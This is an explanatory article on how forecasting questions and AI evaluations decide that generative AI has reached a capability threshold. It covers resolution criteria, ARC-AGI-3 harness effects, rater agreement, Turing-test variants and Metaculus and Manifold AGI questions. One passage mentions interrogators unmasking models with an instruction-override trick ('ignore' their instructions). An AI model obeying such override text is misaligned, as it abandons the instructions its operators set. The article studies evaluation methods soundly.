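# How forecasts and evaluations decide that generative AI has reached a capability threshold

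## From a vague claim to a question that can be settled

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a prompt. People who study, sell, regulate or bet on these systems often want to know when one will be able to do a particular task, such as hold a conversation that passes for human or make a film worth watching. A capability threshold is the level of performance at which they would agree that a system can do the task. Forecasters estimate how likely a future system is to reach the threshold, or when it will, while evaluators test an existing system and report whether it has. Both need a rule for what counts as success and someone to apply it.

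AI forecasters have long used loose thresholds. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) observed that earlier forecasters had mostly tried to predict general machine intelligence, which had no metric, and suggested that this might explain why most of them had done badly. They cited chess as an exception. In the first edition of their AI textbook (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the strongest human players in 1997. Chess already had a universally accepted rating, but good prose has no comparable measure, so anyone forecasting when AI will write it must also develop a way to measure it.

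### Criteria and resolvers

A forecasting question is about a future event and has a fixed set of possible answers: yes or no, a number, or a date. Its resolution criteria specify what counts as each answer, by when, and on what evidence. The resolver is the person, panel, company or program that compares events with these criteria and declares the outcome. Metaculus, an online platform on which thousands of people forecast, likens the criteria to a legal contract because forecasters accept them as the terms of their own scoring. A community should be able to read a good question's criteria before and after the event and agree on whether the outcome satisfies them. A question about the United States' 2050 score in a named index of political freedom meets this standard, while "When will the United States collapse?" does not.

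Only administrators can resolve public questions on Metaculus. They can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes, No or Ambiguous, or they can annul it. They choose Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annul the question when the facts are clear but the criteria do not cover them. For questions that may prove especially important, Metaculus can give the decision to a Resolution Council, which is a named person or group who decides the outcome. Administrators may also clarify an open question or replace an obsolete source with a functional equivalent, so the final criteria may differ from those forecasters first read.

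Words that look harmless can make a question hard to settle. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a 2016 bet about restaurants that regularly sell a cultured meat dish for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide.

Resolvers can disagree even when a question is carefully worded. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write 14,073 "proto-questions", whose general meaning was clear but whose wording was too loose to settle. Other agents added criteria, and filters left 1,499 usable questions. Three agents built on the same model then resolved these and disagreed on 131. One question was whether the US transport department would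 list certain grants on its website during an eleven-week period. One model checked the current page, found a "last updated" stamp inside the period and resolved the question on that basis. Another searched archived copies of the page or, under a different prompt, concluded that the answer could not be verified. A human expert who rechecked 100 of the resolutions found four errors and would have annulled three of the questions. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulment, compared with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus. Their questions concerned rulings, markets, storms and elections, for which somebody usually keeps a record, whereas there is no record of a story's quality until somebody runs a test.

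### A test for short stories

The claim that AI can write good short stories is at best a proto-question. To settle it, a resolver needs an operational criterion, which is a rule that stands in for the vague claim and is stated in terms of things people can observe. The criterion below is invented and has nine parts, and a sensible person could have chosen each of them differently.

The task is to write a complete 2,000 to 5,000 word story in English from a one-paragraph premise. Both length limits are arbitrary. A 500-word maximum would make it much easier to keep the plot consistent, and the premise already leaves the system less to invent. The system can be any model the public can pay to use. If unreleased models counted, the threshold might be reached months earlier, but the resolver would have to rely on the developers' word.

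Elicitation is the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to get a system's best performance. Here it consists of one published prompt, one attempt per premise, no human editing and at most $10 of computing per story. The $10 limit is arbitrary. The limit of one attempt matters more, because if the testers generated twenty drafts and a person picked the best, they would partly measure that person's taste. The sample is 100 premises drawn at random from a pool supplied by writing teachers. Teachers of crime fiction would supply a different pool from teachers of literary fiction. The sample size is a round number, small enough for one editor to read all the stories.

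A rater is a person or model that judges individual outputs, while the resolver settles the whole question. The rater in this test is a fiction editor at a magazine that pays its authors. She reads each story without knowing who or what wrote it and records whether she would print it. This step moves furthest from the original claim, because it replaces "good" with "printable, according to one editor". Critics, novelists or a thousand ordinary readers would each give "good" a different meaning.

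The comparison group is 100 stories by human authors that paying magazines have printed. Unsolicited submissions would set a far lower bar, and prize-winning stories a higher one. Suppose that in a trial round, with the names removed, the editor would print 55 of the 100. A pass mark of 55% would then mean that she finds the system's stories as printable as the ones magazines do print. Because of chance, a system that writes a printable story half the time would still pass about 18% of such tests, and one that does so 60% of the time would fail about 13%.

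The deadline is December 31, 2028. In its approval checklist Metaculus tells moderators to insist on absolute dates, because a reader ten years on may not know what "in the next 100 years" meant. The writer still has to choose whether the stories, or the report on them, must exist by that day. Last comes the source, where the resolver will look: a public report by a named university department or, failing that, by any group that follows the same procedure. Metaculus wants writers to be clear about whether they are forecasting what one source will publish or the truth behind it, and to list fallback sources in the latter case. If nobody runs the test, somebody must already have decided whether the answer is No or the question lapses. The finished question might read:

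> By December 31, 2028 (UTC), will a publicly available AI system write 100 short stories of which an experienced magazine editor, reading blind, would print at least 55? Each story must be 2,000 to 5,000 words long and written from a one-paragraph premise, on one attempt. The system must do this for at most $10 and without human editing. The question will be settled by a public report from the named department or a group following its procedure.

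Most people will repeat the headline, "Will AI write good short stories by 2029?", rather than that sentence, and the headline makes a stronger claim. Metaculus advises writers to match the title to the resolution conditions and to leave dull details to the fine print, but it is hard to follow both pieces of advice. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* thought it really hard to write unambiguous criteria that also fit the headline. The commenter added that it is not uncommon on Metaculus for a technicality to make the official answer differ from the one most people would give.

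*Best practices for question writing*, a guide to questions about AI and other technical subjects, uses the term "spurious resolution" for an outcome that satisfies a question's wording but misses its purpose. A system could pass the test above this way by copying forgotten stories from its training data. A question writer who cannot afford editors may instead use a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for the capability, such as an AI-written story winning a literary prize. This is cheap to check, but the result also depends on who enters and what the jury likes.

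### What a score depends on

The nine choices also govern what the resulting number means. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint, gives an equation for a benchmark result. Without the subscripts on its first and last terms, it reads

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here *Y* is the score, which depends on the model *m*, the benchmark *b* and its version *v*, the protocol *p* (the prompts and the software around the model), the budget *r*, the judge *j* and the date *t*. θ is the model's underlying ability, *h* is the way that version of the benchmark turns ability into a number under the given conditions, and ε is error. Costa does not estimate any of these quantities. The equation lists what has to stay fixed before a difference between two scores can count as a difference between two models.

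A case from September 2026 shows how much the test protocol alone can change a result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. At its release in March, every leading model tested by its organiser, ARC Prize, scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, in two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model tasks and manages its memory and tools during a test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that earlier work remains usable. ARC Prize repeated the runs at six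 settings of reasoning effort, on games it does not publish.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose someone had asked in the spring, without naming a harness, whether an AI system would score 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. On September 3, the answer would have been No based on any figure in the middle column and Yes based on any figure in the right-hand one. The widely quoted 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from each column and come from different effort settings, but the gap is just as clear at equal effort.

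Both harnesses have a legitimate use. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and holds that a future general intelligence ought to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the other to measure how well a model performs with its developer's own memory features. OpenAI had pressed for the second approach in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses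 built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can switch on, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

Readers quickly lose track of such details. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had also published that comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large gap.

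The phrase "human level" also leaves open which people are the reference and how performance is scored. ARC-AGI-3 scores players on how few actions they take, not just on how many games they finish. The Decoder explains that each level earns the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, up to a maximum of 1, so a model that needs 100 actions where the human reference needed 10 earns 1%. The Decoder describes that reference as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's September comparison of Astra with people used the median player among those who completed the level. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the play logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set, so a forecaster who wrote "matches humans" could have meant 48% or 100%.

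A dated forecast extends a series of scores, so one sound score is not enough. Costa tried to build such a forecast from public records up to August 12, 2026, but ended up auditing the records. Of 62 selected systems, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no public compute figure, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon. The evaluation group METR, which measures the horizons, produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Those results share METR's tasks and methods, so they are not independent confirmations. Changes to METR's task set also disrupted the series. For seven systems measured on both an older and a newer version, the slope between the two sets of results was 1.206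 on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one.

Costa picked the 62 systems for the forecast that failed, so the percentages describe that selection, not the whole field. The slope also rests on very few points. The main finding is easier to verify, since anyone can recount how many systems have both figures. As a remedy, Costa proposes that every dated forecast come with a packet giving the target, the benchmark version, the exact test configuration, the joint observations behind the trend, how the sources depend on one another, and a plan for checking the method against past data.

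### Once, reliably, or at a price

Even with the protocol fixed, "can" has several meanings. A single success shows that the task is possible but is little evidence of how often a system will succeed. For example, a system that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten, and almost no chance of ten out of ten. A forecasting question worded "will any AI system ever" requires only one success, but an employer who wants to hand over the work needs to know the success rate.

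Reliability takes many trials to establish. Ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%. To rule out a rate below 90% at the same confidence, a tester needs 29 successes in a row. Costa therefore favours curves that show the probability of success across task lengths, repeated attempts and time budgets, instead of a single figure.

Sometimes people mean that a system could do the thing at a reasonable cost if anybody tried. *Best practices for question writing* has an example about the date when machines could do 100% of jobs about as well as the median employee, for less than 10,000 times the employee's cost. Replace 100% with 99.999% and the answer may move a long way, because a few odd occupations can hold out for uninteresting reasons. The cost limit matters as well. Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098, whereas ARC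 Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. (The first figure covers a whole run and the second a single game.)

A resolver cannot observe what nobody has tried, so a forecast of when AI could do something tends to become a forecast of when someone will make the effort. The guide mentions a forecast of superhuman play at the video game Angry Birds. Few teams were entering the yearly competition, and performance had even declined over the years. The date therefore depended almost entirely on whether anyone with enough money and skill would take up the game, rather than on its difficulty. A test with a sponsor and a budget, like the one for short stories, at least ensures that someone tries.

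### When two raters disagree

Suppose that the testers hire a second editor. Editor A would print 60 of the 100 stories and editor B would print 50.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A fails | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same verdict on the same outputs. The editors agree on 45 + 35 = 80 stories, a rate of 0.80. Some of that agreement would arise even if each editor gave out passes at random, at her own usual rate. Both would then pass a story with probability 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 and both would fail it with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, which makes 0.50 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

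$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more than chance.

Whether a kappa of 0.60 is good depends on the scale used. Medical researchers use kappa often, but they label its values differently. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* counts 0.6 and above as substantial agreement. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which describes the bands as arbitrary, puts 0.60 at the top of "moderate", and *Medical Diagnostic Tests* puts it at the bottom of "moderate".

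For the question about short stories, the label matters less than the totals. Editor A passed 60% of the stories, which meets the 55% pass mark, but editor B passed only 50%. If an easier batch were used, each editor might pass 85 stories, with 75 passed by both. They would again agree on 80 stories, but agreement by chance would rise to 0.745 and kappa would drop to about 0.22. Yet both editors would now declare the threshold met. Kappa describes agreement on individual stories, so raters with a low kappa can still give a resolver a clear verdict on the whole batch, and raters with a higher kappa can give a split one.

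The criteria therefore have to specify in advance how to combine the raters' judgments. If both editors must approve a story, the original batch scores 45 and misses the threshold. If approval by either editor is enough, it scores 65 and passes. The average of the two editors' totals is exactly 55, the minimum needed to pass.

All of these rules depend on each editor applying the same standard from the first story to the last. Criterion drift is a change in the standard that raters or resolvers apply, caused by seeing outputs or by the passage of time. The EvalGen study of people grading model outputs calls it "criteria drift". For example, an editor who would have printed the first tidy ghost story in the pile might reject the thirtieth of its kind, or a resolver might judge "good" by the standards of 2028 when the question's author meant those of 2026.

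## Passing for human: the Turing test as a forecasting target

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to pass for the human, and then decides which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

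That sentence includes a date, a kind of judge, a time limit and a number, so it looks like resolution criteria. Turing meant it as a prediction of how far machines would get by about 2000 and did not call it a pass mark. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, note that he also left open whether the participants should be experts and how to reward them. Later writers filled these gaps in different ways, so the same machine can pass one version of the test and fail another.

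The most literal of these tests uses the forecast as its rule, so a machine passes if it fools interrogators 30% of the time in five minutes. The Daily Dot described the test this way in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed by fooling 33% of its judges. Under this rule, a machine can pass even if interrogators identify it two times out of three. Other researchers set the threshold at 50%, where interrogators do no better than chance.

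### The wager on Long Bets

By then, the technologists Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil already had a $20,000 bet on a much harder version of the test. Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. Their bet was the first on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

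*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his designee, Kapor or his, and a third member chosen by the other two. The committee appoints three judges and three human foils, and the judges must not know the foils. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. The computer and the foils all try to seem human and may invent their life stories.

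The computer must then pass two tests. In the first, each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must label the computer human. In the second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. The ranking is needed because a generous judge could label all four candidates human, which would not show whether the computer seemed as human as the foils.

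With only three judges, the result depends a good deal on luck. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found that interrogators recognised real people as human only 71% of the time in an earlier experiment, where each interrogator talked to a single partner. If a real person with those odds secretly took the computer's place, at least two of three judges would label that person human about 80% of the time. A perfect imitation would therefore fail this first requirement in about one trial in five. Each session has at least three trials, but Kurzweil's rules do not set the number the computer must pass, so the committee will have to decide.

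Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. Until then, the foundation or any committee member, including Kurzweil, can call for a session, but a member who does so would have to find the money for it. The two men may amend the rules only if the rules prove inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. Kurzweil did not claim victory after Goostman's success. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed.

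### A medal without a contest

Hugh Loebner's annual competition, first held in 1991, was a ready-made test with an outside body to declare the result. The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the format of the 2018 finals. Four judges, four programs and four people took part in four rounds. In each round a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program needed to fool half the judges to win the silver medal. Mitsuku, the chatbot that won the lesser bronze medal that year, fell far short of this. The organisers ran the 2019 contest without judges and then discontinued it, and no program ever won silver.

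The post points out that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If each judge in effect tosses a coin, a program fools at least two out of four in 69% of contests. Chance also helps weak programs, since one that fools each judge with a probability of 23% would still win the medal in about 23% of contests. A weak program would presumably fool expert judges with 25 minutes much less often than that, but a panel of four still gives only a rough measure of a program's ability.

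Forecasters kept using the medal after the contest had ended. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September 2021, two years after the last contest. Five people forecast, with a median of July 2031, before Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous in October. A much more popular question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, borrowed the medal's name. In December 2024, the forecast from 791 people was 60%, and the question was closed to new predictions but had not yet been resolved. Another 41 people had forecast how long after the silver test somebody would develop a general AI system, with a median of 1.3 years. That forecast cannot be scored until a resolver decides when, if ever, a system passed the silver test. The medal is also one of four conditions in Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI.

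### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the test that comes closest to Turing's description. They released a preprint in March 2025 and published the journal version in May 2026. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses before analysing the data. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from their university and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

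In each game, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system at once, on a split screen. The human witness was another participant from the same group. The interrogator then chose which one was human and gave a reason. Participants played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, and got no feedback between rounds. A typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

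The AI systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The language models received a basic prompt containing instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human and some background on the game and recent news. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also played with a longer "persona" prompt, which added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

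The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI system for the human.

| System and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) |
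| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) |
| GPT-4o, basic | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) |

Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa with the persona 56% of the time. ELIZA reached 23% and GPT-4o 21%. Under the 30% rule, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have passed overall even with the basic prompt, at 36% and 38%. Among the Prolific workers, ELIZA, which matches keywords and turns statements back into questions, needed only two more wrong verdicts to reach 30%.

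For the journal version, Jones and Bergen added a preregistered replication in which every game ran for a full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Even with the extra time, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of 150 games, LLaMa in 56% of 151 and ELIZA in 17% of 95. The replication recruited only Prolific workers, however, and left out the undergraduates, who had been better judges. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate was nine points lower than in the five-minute games. Chance could easily explain this gap, but it gives no reason to assume that the rate would hold up over two hours.

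### Why 56% is a pass and 73% is a puzzle

Under Jones and Bergen's main rule, a system passes if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at identifying the human. The rule treats the absence of a difference as a finding, so any program would pass if bored interrogators clicked at random. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. Interrogators in both groups told ELIZA from the human at rates well above chance, so they were evidently paying some attention.

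Even with ELIZA as a baseline, the test is easier to pass in a small study, because a model passes if its win rate is not significantly below one half. LLaMa won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, which counts as a pass because a result that far below one half can easily arise by luck. But the result is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true win rate as low as 36%. If LLaMa had kept the same win rate over ten times as many games, the shortfall would have been about three standard errors, and it would have failed. Among the Prolific workers, even GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt, which won 42% of its games, was not significantly below chance.

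Jones and Bergen therefore also tested a stricter hypothesis, that interrogators would pick the machine significantly more than half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona met it in both groups, while LLaMa met it only with the Prolific workers. In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 was borderline and LLaMa did not meet it. So LLaMa's 56% is a pass if the claim is that interrogators could not pick out the human, but it is weak evidence that LLaMa seemed more human than people do.

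Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so reversing every choice would have identified the real human 73% of the time. The conversations therefore contained clues, which the interrogators misread. If the test is strictly one of indistinguishability, GPT-4.5 arguably failed it. Jones and Bergen answer that people vary too, and that some would beat others if both played as witnesses. In their view, the game measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. Some interrogators' reasons for choosing ELIZA support this view, since they said it had been sarcastic or too rude for an AI.

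The persona prompt raised the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human from 36% to 73%, and LLaMa's rate from 38% to 56%. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not invalidate the result, since people also wrote ELIZA's rules, and a model with no prompt would fail trivially by admitting that it was an AI. Their argument is fair if the question is whether somebody can make a current model pass for human, but the result is less convincing as evidence of what the model can work out for itself. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but are perhaps less able to figure out what that would take. The human witnesses had no character to play, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played a slangy, introverted 19-year-old.

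The judges, who were untrained, made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for breaking a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them, but few did either. In these data, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy. However, the researchers did not recruit specialists, pay for correct answers or let people practise with feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether experts would have done much better.

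Other researchers expect the choice of judges to matter. A contribution to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes a two-phase test. The first phase identifies people who are good at telling humans from machines, and only those people judge the programs in the second. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) tests the same models in two environments and concludes that the setting, participants and duration all play essential roles in the outcome.

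### The wager's rules applied to the result

Jones and Bergen's design fits some of the wager's clauses but not the rest. The conversations were in text, the witnesses were strangers, and both sides could lie. The rules would also permit the persona prompt, because they allow the computer any nonbiological technology and a fictional history.

| Clause | Kurzweil and Kapor | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
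| Who runs the test | A committee with both bettors or their designees on it | Two researchers |
| Judges | Three, picked by the committee | Students and paid online workers |
| Human competitors | Three | One per game |
| Interview | Two hours with each candidate | Five or 15 minutes for both witnesses together |
| Verdict | A label for each candidate, and a ranking of all four | A choice between two |
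| Pass mark | "Human" from two judges of three, and a median rank level with or above two foils | Interrogators not significantly better than chance |

The largest difference is time. An interrogator who divided five minutes evenly gave the machine two and a half minutes, while the wager's rules allow 120, which is 48 times as long. Even the 15-minute games leave a factor of 16. The pass marks cannot be converted into each other either. Interrogators in the experiment had to call exactly one witness human, while the wager's judges may call all four candidates human, or none. The wager also ranks the machine against three humans, and a game with one human competitor cannot produce that ranking. Kurzweil therefore cannot win the wager on this result, even if journalists report that AI has passed the Turing test.

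Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts mostly with play money, has a market titled *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* It resolves only on the Long Now Foundation's announcement, and its creator has ruled out every other Turing test. Traders put Kurzweil's chances at 60% in July 2025. Matthew Barnett (2020) posted the same question on Metaculus as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, where 525 forecasters put the probability at 85% in October 2025.

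### Long, informed and adversarial

Barnett later wrote his own definition for the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). He considered it a clearer marker of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can. "Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that all the judges and human competitors have an expert's understanding of current AI systems and how they fail. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the AI while the human competitors do their best to prove themselves human.

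The pass mark, by contrast, is lenient. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors, or one competitor out of five. A machine that every judge ranked next to last would pass Barnett's test but fail Kurzweil's. With only one human competitor, Barnett's mark is a 50% win rate, which both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached overall with the persona prompt. Those results don't meet his definition because the tests were too short and the participants not expert enough.

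Barnett did not specify the number of judges or the format. Metaculus administrators are to decide whether a test was well designed and to exclude cheating and conflicts of interest, so the resolution still depends a good deal on their judgment. *Does the adversarial Turing test exist* describes the same problem with a similar definition. It reports finding no actual protocol behind the phrase "adversarial Turing test" and offers a draft of one, with blinding, control conditions and statistics chosen in advance.

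In October 2025, the median forecast among 175 forecasters was that an AI would pass Barnett's test by May 10, 2029. This implies a somewhat better than even chance of a pass by the end of 2029, compared with 85% for the wager. The two groups of forecasters may differ, but Barnett's test also uses experts as both judges and human contestants, which is a plausible reason to expect a later date.

### When a market's author leaves

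Traders on Manifold use such tests to settle the larger question of when AGI will arrive. The market *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI system exists that can pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". Its description cites Barnett's question or the wager for criteria and labels the market's own criteria a draft. When Jones and Bergen's preprint appeared, one trader took it as strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or soon would. Another, who had tried the online version, thought little of the participants, because anyone who picks the machine as the human more than half the time would do better by guessing at random. A third took "high quality" to mean AI experts as judges, human foils with science doctorates, and interviews that each last hours.

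Other traders wondered whether anyone would ever hold the test. One asked how they could know that existing systems would not already pass it. Another answered that no test was planned, so the best hope of an early resolution was for Kapor or Kurzweil to concede. A third expected that no developer would train an AI to lie as well as the test demands, in which case Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules. The market's headline figure on Manifold, a probability-weighted average of possible years, moved from 2032 in December 2025 to 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 by May, when Jones and Bergen's article came out.

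A related Manifold market, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, belonged to a series with one market for each year up to 2048. It loosely described AGI as a system that could reason, plan, "learn quickly, and learn from experience", and would resolve Yes if somebody created and publicly announced such a system before 2026. In the spring of 2025, traders learned that the market's creator had deleted their account. The price was around 5%, but the later markets in the series, some of them above 80%, also needed someone to resolve them.

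A trader named dreev, who disclosed a large bet on No, proposed that the whole series should follow *AGI When?* and depend on a Turing test. Several others objected. One considered learning from experience the key to the question, and the new rule would drop that requirement. Another objection was that if nobody ran a test, traders would be betting on when somebody did. A third was that leading developers were training their models not to deceive people, so a test of deception might come a year or two late. Dreev suggested that everyone could at least agree that AGI would have to pass a long, informed, adversarial test. One trader disagreed even with this, because he or she thought many humans would fail if the examiners seriously suspected them of being machines.

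Some people were already trading on the possible substitute rules, and one trader asked that moderators with no position in the markets make the decision. Cancelling the markets would have avoided a ruling, but it would also have taken back profits that traders had already made.

The alternative with the most support was the "drop-in remote worker", an idea dreev took from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Under this definition, an AI system would count as AGI if it could do everything a remote worker can do on a computer, including video calls, email and programming, at least as well as people do. One trader replied that such a system might do the job without learning quickly, and so would not meet the original description. Another was content to keep the existing wording, assuming the market would resolve Yes only once AGI was obvious to ordinary people.

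## Two Metaculus questions on general AI

Two older Metaculus questions define general AI with a checklist, so a resolver can check each requirement separately, whereas the Manifold traders had to interpret a single loose sentence. The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened on January 18, 2020, and about 1,700 people had forecast on it by October 2025.

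A copy from March 2023 preserves the criteria under an earlier title, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The system must be able to:

- convince the judges "reliably" in a Turing test set at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
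- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all four tasks. The criteria describe them as easy for a typical college-educated person, but the third requires a 75th-percentile exam score, and three-quarters of test takers score below that.

The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it qualifies. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The official date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the ruling comes much later.

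### The Loebner item

The contest behind the first item no longer exists, so somebody would have to recreate it. Metaculus administrators noted that judges in past contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, and concluded that the item means "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", which excludes judges with little or no knowledge of the field. Jones and Bergen's untrained interrogators would therefore not count, and nobody appears to have run a test that meets this standard.

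*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, written in 2023, argues that this is the hardest of the four items because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. In the comments on *Is weakly general AI already possible*, from the same period, one reader suggested board games, which a judge could play by text and which GPT-4 played badly. Current models may play better, but a judge could still ask for something that commercial chatbots refuse to write. A system can also reveal itself by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, creator of the chatbot Mitsuku, observed that giving an exact figure for Norway's population would not sound very human.

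The word "reliably" is also hard to apply, because the criteria do not specify how many wins are enough. Even a perfect imitation can lose a four-judge contest by chance, and it would win three in a row only about a third of the time.

### Winograd sentences and SAT pages

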